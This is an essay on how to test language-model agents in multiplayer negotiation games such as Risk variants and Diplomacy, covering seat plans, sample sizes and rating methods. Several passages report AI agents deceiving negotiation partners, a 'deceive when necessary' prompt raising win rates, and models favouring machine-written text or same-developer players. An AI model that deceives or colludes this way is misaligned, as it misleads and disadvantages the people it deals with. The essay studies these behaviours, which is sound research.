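People don't share a language model's policy, so games that include them show how the model negotiates with players whose habits may be quite different. PieArena's sessions with students had only two players each. In larger games, the models can also make deals with one another, and a person can play them off against each other.

### One person and three models

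The most detailed comparison comes from *Cooperate to Compete*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in April 2026. Their game is a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, most of which belong to one of four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

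Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. Nothing enforces the deals they make. A player can also place up to two troops per turn on an opponent's territory. The player can't use these troops at home, so they are mainly something to trade.

Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three models from a pool of six: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and three weaker models from the same developers. The researchers then replayed the 82 starting positions without people, using models drawn at random from the pool ("reference agents"). They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from the same positions.

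| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals closed without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.063 | 0.382 | 0.519 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

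With four players, an average player wins 25 percent of games. People won significantly more often than the reference agents, but half of the pool is weaker models. Against the same kind of opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as people.

People and Gemini had similar win rates, but people received over five times as many promises of troops as they gave, while Gemini gave almost twice as many as it received. Hard bargaining is therefore not the only way to win this game, and the table alone can't show how much it helped people win.

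The paper says people closed deals 73.5 percent of the time in its introduction and a results table, but 83.5 percent in its main discussion of the results. Both figures are well below the models' rates, so the conclusion that people walk away more often holds whichever is correct.

A more important problem is the claim in the paper's abstract that people are significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. People did keep significantly fewer promises than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But people kept 65.4 percent of their promises and the reference agents kept 70.2 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The abstract also highlights a difference in deals closed without a counteroffer, but between people and the reference agents this difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

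Keeping promises is only one part of honesty, and Gemini misled its partners more often than the reference agents did, even though it kept more of its promises. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, read the agents' private reasoning and found deception in 31.2 percent of Gemini's negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent of the reference agents'. The researchers had no private reasoning to read for people, so they could not compare people's rate of deception with the models'.

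### Easy agreement without copies

The reference agents closed 94 percent of their negotiations, even though they were usually talking to a different model. If the random draw allowed repeats, any two players would have been the same model only about one time in six, so a shared policy can't explain most of these agreements. A general tendency to agree, which several developers' models may have acquired in training, fits the results better.

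The researchers ran no games with one model in all four seats, so the study can't show how much copies would add. Copies might agree even more often, although an agreement rate of 94 percent leaves little room for that. They might also differ from mixed groups in how many promises they keep, which would matter more.

The rate of deals without a counteroffer also depends on both sides, because it includes deals in which the opponent accepted at once. The 56.3 percent rate for people therefore includes deals in which a model immediately accepted a person's offer. People could have accepted models' first offers at a lower rate.

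When deals are not binding, a player can also accept every proposal and decide later which ones to honor. But the reference agents carried out 70 percent of what they had promised, so most of their agreements did affect their later actions.

### Would the winning prompts work on people?

The researchers then changed one agent's instructions and left its opponents unchanged, this time with 162 starting positions. They also tested an agent that could not negotiate.

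| Change to the agent | Games won | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.2% | |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Propose deals that favor itself | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The loss from removing negotiation suggests that deals matter in this game. None of the three gains is significant under a strict correction for five comparisons, which would require p-values below 0.01. The gains also depend on the other players keeping their original instructions. If all four players followed the same advice, they would still average no more than 25 percent.

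The researchers tested these instructions only against other models, and there is reason to expect weaker results against people. The agent that proposed more self-serving deals still closed 95 percent of its negotiations, so its opponents rarely walked away, whereas people did so more often. The agent that asked for troops nearly doubled the promises it received, from 0.29 to 0.56 per deal, but people in the earlier games promised almost none. The effect of deception is harder to predict because it depends on whether people notice it and how they respond.

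A test with one person and three models could also produce a misleading result. An agent might win more games by exploiting the two other models, without gaining any advantage over the person. Researchers would need to record what the person agreed to and did, as well as who won.

### Cicero among six people

The best-known test with people is older. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an agent for full-press Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it combines a language model with a separate planning program. The language model is small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and learned from about 40,000 human games that included messages. Each turn, Cicero works roughly as follows:

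1. It predicts what every other player will do, based on the board and its conversations with them.
2. It chooses moves for itself, along with moves it would like its partner to make.
3. The language model writes a message that fits those moves.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away too much.
5. When a reply arrives, Cicero plans again.

Like Diplodocus, it went through self-play training with a penalty for moving too far from human play.

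Cicero played 40 games in an online league, each with six people who were not told that an agent was in their game. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, about 1.8 times an equal one-seventh share. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize that this is more than double the 12.4 percent average of its 82 opponents. Because the scores have a fixed total, a higher score for Cicero lowers the others' average, which here has to be (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4 percent.

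This is strong evidence that Cicero could win among people, since no other player shared its policy. It is weaker evidence that Cicero won by talking, because Diplodocus did about as well against people in games without messages, although it faced different players.

### Tactics more than talk

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues first ran 180 games in which Cicero played every seat. Only three of the seven copies could send messages. In some games they sent ordinary messages, in some only messages about moves, and in others random messages from old games. The best real messages gained a copy only about 0.2 supply centers more than random ones did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centers.

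This result alone does not prove that talk is useless to Cicero. Copies that plan alike may already expect one another's moves and so have less to discuss. Messages could be more useful with people, whose plans are harder for Cicero to guess.

The researchers therefore also ran 24 games with two to four people each, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. Wins per seat are a fairer comparison, and by that measure Cicero was still clearly stronger, winning 20 percent of the time, compared with at most 6 percent for people.

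To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded the moves each player planned before the talks began. A suggestion succeeded if the listener ended up making the suggested move and had not planned it before. These were the success rates:

| | Listener is a person | Listener is Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion from a person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Suggestion from Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. When Cicero was the listener, the speaker's identity made little difference. Cicero won more games but was less persuasive, which supports the view that its tactics mattered more than its diplomacy.

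Copies of Cicero persuaded each other least of all. It can still be true that copies agree easily, because this measure counts only changes of plan. If two copies had already planned to help each other, their messages could not count as persuasion, however well they cooperated.

*Cooperate to Compete* cites this work as a reason for using a simpler board, on which planning ability should matter less. Its results suggest this helped, since an agent that could not negotiate won little more than half as often as one that could.

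#### Lies to a machine

Wongkamjan and colleagues told players in advance that a computer was in the game, and asked them to mark their own lies and any they suspected from others. The paper reports that, of all the messages people sent, 3.7 percent were lies to Cicero and 0.6 percent were lies to other people. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of player, lies made up about 5.3 percent for Cicero and 2.0 percent for people, a ratio of less than three to one instead of six to one.

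The human players also trusted Cicero less. They suspected 14.4 percent of its messages and 7.1 percent of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, according to an automatic detector. Only about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were real, so the comparison of commitments is rough. People also caught only five of the 45 lies they told one another. A model instructed to deceive might therefore succeed against people too, at least until its broken promises became obvious.

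### Knowing that a player is a machine

People may have lied to Cicero because they knew or guessed it was an AI, or because it was usually their strongest rival. Other experiments separate the effect of a player's identity from the effect of how it plays.

The "machine penalty" is the tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), describes it as a recurrent finding. It cites a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which a cooperative bot drew less cooperation from people once they knew it was a bot.

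*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) provides the evidence closest to coalition-building. In the experiment, 2,234 people played in groups of three to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. People made every decision, but the screen labeled some of them "AI" to their opponents. Players did not know their own labels, so any difference in how labeled and unlabeled players fared came from how others treated them.

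In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18 percent less per round than players labeled human. When players labeled human faced one opponent with each label, their opening proposals offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled AI also joined slightly fewer final agreements, 83.5 percent compared with 88.2 percent. Exclusion accounted for only 29 percent of the difference in earnings, and the rest came from worse terms when they were included. Counting only how often a model joins the winning coalition would therefore miss most of this disadvantage.

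The gap was larger when two of the three players had the human label. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on a person's behalf, so a person who sends an agent to bargain could get less. Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether people thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. Expecting it to accept less would have been reasonable in *Cooperate to Compete*, where models agreed to most of what opponents proposed.

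That study included no games with only human players, so the people's reluctance to promise troops may be how they usually bargain, or it may partly be how they treat machines.

#### Hiding the label, or talking

The penalty seems to depend on people knowing that they face a model. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied 3,552 people in two-player economic games. Fairness, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that ChatGPT was making their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a model. Players in Cicero's league games were not told that they were playing with a model, so those games may have been socially easier for Cicero than an openly labeled test.

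Labels may also matter less in games where, unlike in Diplomacy, players can't see who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behavior, not the partners' labels, predicted cooperation when people received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole.

Conversation can make a large difference. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

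| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |

With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games. There was therefore no machine penalty when players could talk, but the experiment doesn't show that talking removed one, because it had no games between two people without chat.

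Participants also used different strategies with people and with the model, even though they cooperated at similar rates. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, while the most common against the model was to cooperate unconditionally. The model nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so participants seldom had to decide how to respond to a defection. People might not keep cooperating unconditionally with a model that broke its promises.

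People can also learn what to expect from their partners. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied small mixed groups in which people chose whom to deal with. The bots were more generous than people, but people did not choose them more often when their identity was hidden. When it was revealed, people chose the bots less often at first, then more often as they learned which kind of partner treated them better. A single short game with a labeled model could therefore underestimate how well the model would do over time.

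### Models that prefer machine-written text

Models may also treat people differently, even without a label. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI-AI Bias*, gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one by a person and one by a language model. The models mostly preferred the machine-written version. For products, every model chose GPT-4's description over the human one between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36 percent of the time.

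This could be a preference for machine-written text in general or for a model's own style. Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* to find out which. The original study had used the same five models as writers and judges, so he could apply the breakdown from the earlier payoff formula, with g representing any extra preference a model had for its own writing.

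The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question is relevant to his business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

If the same preference extends to negotiation, it would persist when other models replace copies, because the models would all favor one another's proposals and only a person at the table would be at a disadvantage. But offers in a negotiation have payoffs, unlike product descriptions, so a player has good reason to prefer a clumsy offer of two supply centers to an elegant offer of one. The games with people show little sign of this disadvantage. Cicero followed people's suggestions slightly more often than those of its copies,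 and people won more than their share of games against three models in *Cooperate to Compete*.

### Several people and several models

A game needs at least two people and two models to test whether people will form an alliance against the models or whether models will ally with each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 games meet that condition, but every model player was a copy of Cicero. They compared, message by message, how people and Cicero treated human and Cicero partners, but did not test whether people formed lasting alliances with other people, or Cicero with its other copies. No published negotiation game appears to combine several people with several different language models.

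Some mixed groups have played other kinds of games. *Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (2024) held debates in which three people and three language-model agents could choose whom to talk to, and found no sign that people or agents talked mainly to their own kind. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), students chat with an equal number of models that impersonate them, and try to vote the models out. Because that game puts people and models on opposing sides, it can't show whether they would have chosen to divide that way.

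The clearest evidence of how several copies of a model can affect a group of people comes from a task without bargaining. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and copies of one model described an abstract shape for 40 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The researchers then measured how similar the group's descriptions had become.

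| Share of agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with people only |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | About 4% higher |

A few agents helped the group agree on a description, mostly in the people's style. With more agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up 75 percent of the group, it agreed again, but on a description in the agents' style, with words like "triangle" and "square" where people had written about a sitting rabbit.

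The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. They didn't need to plan anything together. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model for a third of the group, the disruption disappeared, so the effect depends on the model as well as the number of copies.

Copies of one model in a negotiation could gain influence in the same way, by independently making similar proposals until people see those proposals as normal. Different models might do this less if their habits differ, or almost as much if they learned similar habits from similar text. Chen and colleagues used only one model in each group, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

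## Which seat plan supports a claim about coalition-building

Any claim about how well a model negotiates is also a claim about the players it negotiates with, so the seat plan has to match the claim. In the table below, A is the model the claim is about.

| Claim | Seat plan | Control | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of A can agree among themselves | A in every seat | Copies of another model, and a version of the game with no worthwhile deal | Whether A can agree with or persuade any other player |
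| A out-bargains B | A and B in the same negotiations, swapping roles and speaking order | Games between two copies of each model, to show what each role is worth | How A does against a third model, or whether it can win allies |
| A builds coalitions among unfamiliar models | One A among models from several developers, with rotating seats | A reference model in A's place, with and without messages | How A does among people, or among models unlike those tested |
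| A builds coalitions among people | One A among several people, who can also ally with each other | A person in A's place, and games that hide or reveal that A is a model | How A does once people know its habits, or at a table with other models |
| A does well in a stated mix of players | Random draws from that mix for every other seat, including copies of A | A reference model in A's place, with the same draws | How A does in a different mix, or why it does well |

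Supporting the first claim requires a game with no worthwhile deal, because otherwise a model that agrees to everything would look like a good negotiator. To choose models for PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had copies of each candidate model negotiate a sale in which no deal could leave both sides better off, and kept only the models that reliably walked away.

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) comes close to the right seat plan for the third claim. Seven different models play under neutral names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Over 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 games it played, or 45 percent. If all seven players were equal, each would win about 14 percent. To win, GPT-5.5 needed votes from players who were free to vote for someone else. But many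 of its opponents were much weaker, and, as with the vote calls in Survivor, some of its success may reflect good prediction rather than persuasion.

### Playing in the majority or the minority

A model may do well as the only one of its kind and badly as part of a majority, or the reverse. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a test protocol around this difference. Their example is a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

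The protocol separates the rules of a game from the players in it. Developers may train their agents on the game as much as they like, but never with the background players, which the testers hold back like the questions of an exam. The agents under test are the focal players, and their score is the average over the focal seats only. There are three ways to fill the seats:

- In visitor mode, background players outnumber focal players. This usually tests whether a newcomer can recognize and follow the group's conventions.
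- In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players. This usually tests whether the group's cooperation survives contact with a few strangers.
- In universalization mode, a single focal policy takes every seat. This is a same-model game, and it shows what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

In Diplomacy, model A would be a visitor if it held one seat and six other models held the rest, and a resident if its copies held five seats and two other models held the rest. Visitor mode is the better test of coalition-building among unfamiliar models, because A has no copies to ally with.

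Leibo and colleagues applied the protocol to agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds, training a group together for each of 21 games. Some agents learned from the group's average reward instead of their own. In a stag hunt, where a joint plan pays best but is risky if others don't join in, these agents did about as well with their training partners as agents that learned from their own reward. With unfamiliar players, their scores fell much closer to those of agents acting at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

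Although learning from the group's reward was a weakness in one game, only agents trained this way did significantly better than random in another, where players had to clean a river so that berries would grow.

In a game about steering chemical reactions, one training method produced agents that did well with their training partners and with strangers, but badly in universalization mode, where one agent's policy fills every seat. The agents had specialized, and each relied on others to do the remaining jobs. A same-model game can therefore understate how well a policy does in a mixed population, as well as overstate it.

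Leibo and colleagues also recorded how the background players fared. This matters for claims about coalitions because a focal player could win with the same score by leading its allies into losses or by making deals that leave them better off. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) brought this protocol to language models. It reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, in which 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model. Each team wrote only the program around the model, which could add, for example, memory or extra reasoning steps.

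The agents played characters in five kinds of story. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, contestants played mini-games on a reality show, and village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders. Teams practiced for two months on public scenarios. The organizers then tested the agents on new scenarios with unfamiliar background players, in both visitor and resident modes.

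The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following conventions, by 10 to 20 percentage points for each. Persuasion was also the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline. Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during practice, which suggests that the teams had tailored them to the practice scenarios.

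The leading agents then played one another in a final, together with the baseline. Their order changed considerably:

| Agent | Rating against the organizers' players | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
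| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which turns a rating gap into a predicted win rate. Before the final, the leader was 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, then in fourth place, which implies a win rate of only about 53 percent. The agents were nearly tied, so a change in order is not surprising. In the final, the winner was 128 points ahead of the early leader, which implies a win rate of about 68 percent. Three other ranking methods gave the same top three in the final but placed the early leader fourth instead of last. The first ranking therefore predicted the final poorly, but "from first to last" overstates the evidence that the early leader collapsed.

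The winning team's agent looked for common ground among the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit. That is promising behavior for a coalition-builder, but the contest can't show that the agent would succeed among unfamiliar models, because the same small model wrote every agent's messages. The teams' programs gave the agents different policies, but the agents probably shared much of their language and many of their habits. The organizers also designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone, whereas a coalition in Diplomacy gains at someone else's expense.

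### A seven-seat design for Diplomacy

To support the third claim in the table, a study needs different models in the other seats and a way to isolate the effect of talking. A Diplomacy study could provide both.

The seat plan would start with seven games in which one copy of A plays the same six opponents. After each game, every player would move to the next country on a fixed list, so A would play each of the seven countries once. The researchers should shuffle the order of the players before the next lineup so that the same models don't keep following one another through the list.

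The six opponents should come from six developers other than A's. With two candidate models per developer, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible lineups. Other models from A's developer are excluded because voters in Murphy's game tended to favor finalists from their own developer. When the two finalists came from different developers, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than other voters were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists and 3.7 points for Anthropic's, and the latter was not statistically significant. Neutral names hid the models' identities, so the voters may have responded to a familiar style of play or argument.

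Next, the researchers replay every game with a reference model in A's place, keeping the opponents and countries the same. *Cooperate to Compete* used matched starting positions in a similar way. The reference model's result is a better baseline than one-seventh, since any competent player may beat that figure against weak opponents. Ideally, the reference model plays about as well as A when nobody can talk, so a difference that appears only with messages is unlikely to be a difference in tactics.

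#### The effect of messages

The researchers then repeat all the games without messages, for both A and the reference model. The results below are invented.

| | Wins with messages | Wins without messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26% | 19% | +7 points |
| Reference model | 17% | 15% | +2 points |

A's extra gain from messages is 7 − 2, or 5 points. Duffy and colleagues used this four-part structure to compare o3 and Kimi-K2, but with only one kind of opponent and one country.

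The reference model is necessary because messages change the game for everyone. They let A recruit allies, but they also let A's opponents organize against it. Silencing only A, as *Cooperate to Compete* did with its agent, instead measures what A loses when everyone else can still make deals. That loss could be large even for a mediocre negotiator, because a silent player is an easy target.

#### Names and a second copy

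In the main games, the players should see only neutral names. In a further set of games, they would see which model plays each country. If model A gains more support when its name is visible, some of that support comes from what the other models believe about A, not from what A does in the game. Swapping two models' names would test this more directly, but it would deceive the players.

The last addition is a second copy of A, which replaces one opponent. There are 7 × 6, or 42, ways to assign two players to the seven countries, so a full rotation takes 42 games. Researchers can then compare how often each player supports the copy with how often it supported the model the copy replaced. The figures here, again invented, are the share of turns in which a player gave this support.

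| Supporting player | Support for the copy | Support for the model it replaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 18% | +12 points |
| The other models | 22% | 16% | +6 points |

The other models also support the copy more than they supported the model it replaced, so about 6 of A's 12 extra points may arise because A's policy attracts support in general. The remaining 6 suggest favoritism between copies. Comparing games with hidden and visible names would then help show whether that favoritism comes from shared habits or from reasoning about similarity.

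#### What to measure

Winning is the final test, but it comes too late in the game to show who helped whom. Three measures together give a better picture:

- Support received is the number of times another power supports one of A's units. It costs the supporter a move and is easy to count from the orders. Games without messages supply the baseline, since players sometimes support each other without talking.
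- Proposals accepted is the share of A's specific requests that the other player actually carries out. A verbal yes isn't enough, because models say yes to almost everything. If the researchers also record each player's plans before the talks, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did with Cicero, they can leave out requests for moves the player was going to make anyway.
- Score gained through messages is the 5-point figure from the example above. It shows whether the support was worth having.

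A model could do well on the first two measures and badly on the third if it spends its turns arranging help that it doesn't need. It could also gain from messages without receiving any support, for example by persuading its neighbors not to attack. Researchers therefore need to count promises of peace separately. Following Leibo and colleagues, they should also compare the scores of A's allies with the scores the same models earned beside the reference model.

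### How many games, and how many partners?

Suppose the researchers first want to know whether A wins more than one-seventh of its games. The number of games they need depends on the size of the effect they hope to detect:

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the baseline win rate and p₁ is the rate the study should be able to detect. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, counting errors in both directions, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With p₀ = 1/7 and p₁ = 0.25, the formula gives (0.686 + 0.365)² / 0.107², which rounds up to 97 games. Fourteen lineups of seven games each would make 98.

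Twenty games would be far too few for this purpose, since a measured win rate of 25 percent would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

Comparing A with a reference model takes more games because both win rates are uncertain. If A's true win rate is 25 percent and the reference model's is one-seventh, each model needs about 215 games, or 31 lineups of seven games each. The number could be smaller if matched games tend to have similar outcomes.

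The gain from messages is even harder to detect. With 217 games in each of the four groups, the 5-point gain in the example would have a standard error of about 5.3 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,930 games per group, or more than 7,700 in all. Duffy and colleagues' 20-game tests cost $15 to $250 per model, or $0.75 to $12.50 a game, with six small, cheap opponents.

One way to get more information from each game is to use a finer score than winning or losing. Murphy notes that rewarding only the winner slows down the estimation of skill. Another way is to rely more on support and proposals, which occur many times in every game. But an early alliance can affect all 50 proposals in a game, so they can't be counted as 50 independent tests. Murphy allowed for this in his 3,601 final-vote observations by treating those from the same game as related when he calculated the margin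 of error.

#### Six opponents may count as fewer than two

The opponents are a sample too, and different models may respond to A's proposals in similar ways. Let ρ be the correlation between two partners' responses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The average response of m partners then carries as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

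m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between partners | Six partners count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 (six copies) | 1 |

If the correlation ρ between partners is 0.5, six partners count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more partners of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred would count as slightly less than two. The right value of ρ for negotiation is unknown because the measured similarities between models don't come from bargaining. Giving every model the same saved offers, as suggested earlier, could supply an estimate.

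More games against one set of opponents do not solve this problem. Suppose A's true win rate is 25 percent on average but varies from lineup to lineup with a standard deviation of 6 points. The uncertainty about A's average then has two parts:

standard error = √(0.06² / k + 0.1875 / n)

Here k is the number of lineups, n is the total number of games, and 0.1875 is the variance of a single game at a 25 percent win rate.

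| Lineups | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 7.4 points |
| 1 | 980 | 6.2 points |
| 14 | 98 | 4.7 points |

Playing 98 games spread over 14 lineups leaves less uncertainty than playing ten times as many against one lineup, because the first part of the formula shrinks only when researchers add lineups. The calculation somewhat understates the uncertainty, since lineups drawn from the same 12 models overlap. A claim about "unfamiliar models" in general depends on how many truly different models took part.

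### What a rating assumes

Studies with many models usually reduce the results to one rating per model. Elo predicts the probability that player i beats player j from their ratings r:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

An Elo lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of about 76 percent. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts win rates, but it is usually written with a strength λ for each player, so that i beats j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j). Chess organizations update Elo ratings game by game, whereas researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once, as He and colleagues do for *SocialGym*.

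Plackett–Luce extends the idea to games with more players. Player i wins with probability equal to its strength, λ_i, divided by the sum of all players' strengths. Murphy estimated GPT-5.5's strength at 5.64 and GPT-5.2's at 3.10, on a scale where a typical model is near 1. Against six opponents of strength 1, GPT-5.5 should win 5.64/11.64, or 48 percent of the time. If GPT-5.2 replaces one of them, this falls to 5.64/13.74, or 41 percent.

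Under Plackett–Luce, only the opponents' total strength matters, so six opponents who distrust one another are as hard to beat as six equally strong opponents who form an alliance. That assumption is a poor fit for a game about coalitions. Murphy acknowledges that the preference for finalists from the same developer calls the rating model into question, because a player's chances may depend on who the other players are.

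All three methods also assume that skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors violates this assumption, and so can real programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go involving the program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network.

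| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Each program beats the next one in the circle, and Elo ratings give the wrong favorite in two of the three matches. No set of ratings could predict all three winners, because each program would need a higher rating than the next one around the circle.

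When players beat one another in a cycle, their ratings also depend on how many copies of each take part. If X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each 99 percent of the time, then each has an average win rate of 50 percent. Adding a second copy of Z lowers X's average to 34 percent and raises Y's to 66 percent, although no player's skill has changed. A tournament that includes four similar models from one developer could favor whichever rival plays well against them.

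Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. It uses a meta-game in which two people each choose a mix of players and try to beat the other's mix. Nash averaging rates every player by its results against the equilibrium mix of this meta-game. With X, Y and Z, that mix is a third of each. If a second Z joins, the two copies split Z's third, and all the players remain tied.

With Nash averaging, a small change in the results can shift the equilibrium mix abruptly. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the method may also judge agents on just a few tasks when data from many more are available. Nash averaging works only for two sides with opposed interests, so it doesn't cover most negotiations. The method in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also ignores duplicates, but it allows for any number of players and for partly shared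 interests. It uses a broader kind of equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be correlated, and rates each strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it.

Ignoring duplicates helps when they only reflect which models a study happened to include, but it is a mistake for the fifth claim in the table. If 60 percent of the agents in a market run the same model, a newcomer will mostly meet that model, so its results against that model should count for 60 percent of its average. For such a claim, an average weighted by the stated mix is better than any of these ratings.

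A rating also covers only the games used to calculate it. In *SocialGym*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in three of the games. A good rating in Diplomacy would therefore be weak evidence about how a model forms coalitions in other games.

### When copies are the right opponents

Same-model games are cheap because researchers need access to only one model and can choose a small one. A seven-player game also produces seven players' worth of messages and promises from the model under study, compared with one player's worth when it has a single seat. The seven records are related, but they still help researchers find common mistakes before paying for a larger experiment.

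Same-model populations also give researchers more control. If a new prompt makes seven copies keep more promises, researchers can rule out an update to another developer's model as the cause. This control may matter more than variety when a study compares two prompts or two sets of rules. Researchers still need to test the result with other players, since a prompt that encourages trust among copies may only make a model easier to exploit.

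The best reason to use copies is that a model may meet them in practice, as when a company runs one model for every department that negotiates over a shared budget. Each copy in the test should then have the instructions it would have in practice. The company benefits from agreement even when it depends on the copies' shared policy, but it also risks having every copy make the same mistake.

Wide use doesn't by itself justify a game with nothing but copies. Suppose each of the other six seats in a seven-player game goes to a copy of A with a fixed probability, equal to A's share of the market:

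| A's market share | No copies among the other six | One to five copies | Six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 47% | Almost never |
| 30% | 12% | 88% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | Almost never | 47% | 53% |

At a market share of 30 percent, an all-copy table would come up less than once in a thousand games, but A would meet at least one copy of itself in 88 percent of them. A design that always excludes copies would also leave out most games in such a market. Even at 60 percent, nearly every table is mixed. The most relevant games therefore have two, three or four copies of A among other players, because the copies could form a bloc and the others could unite against it.
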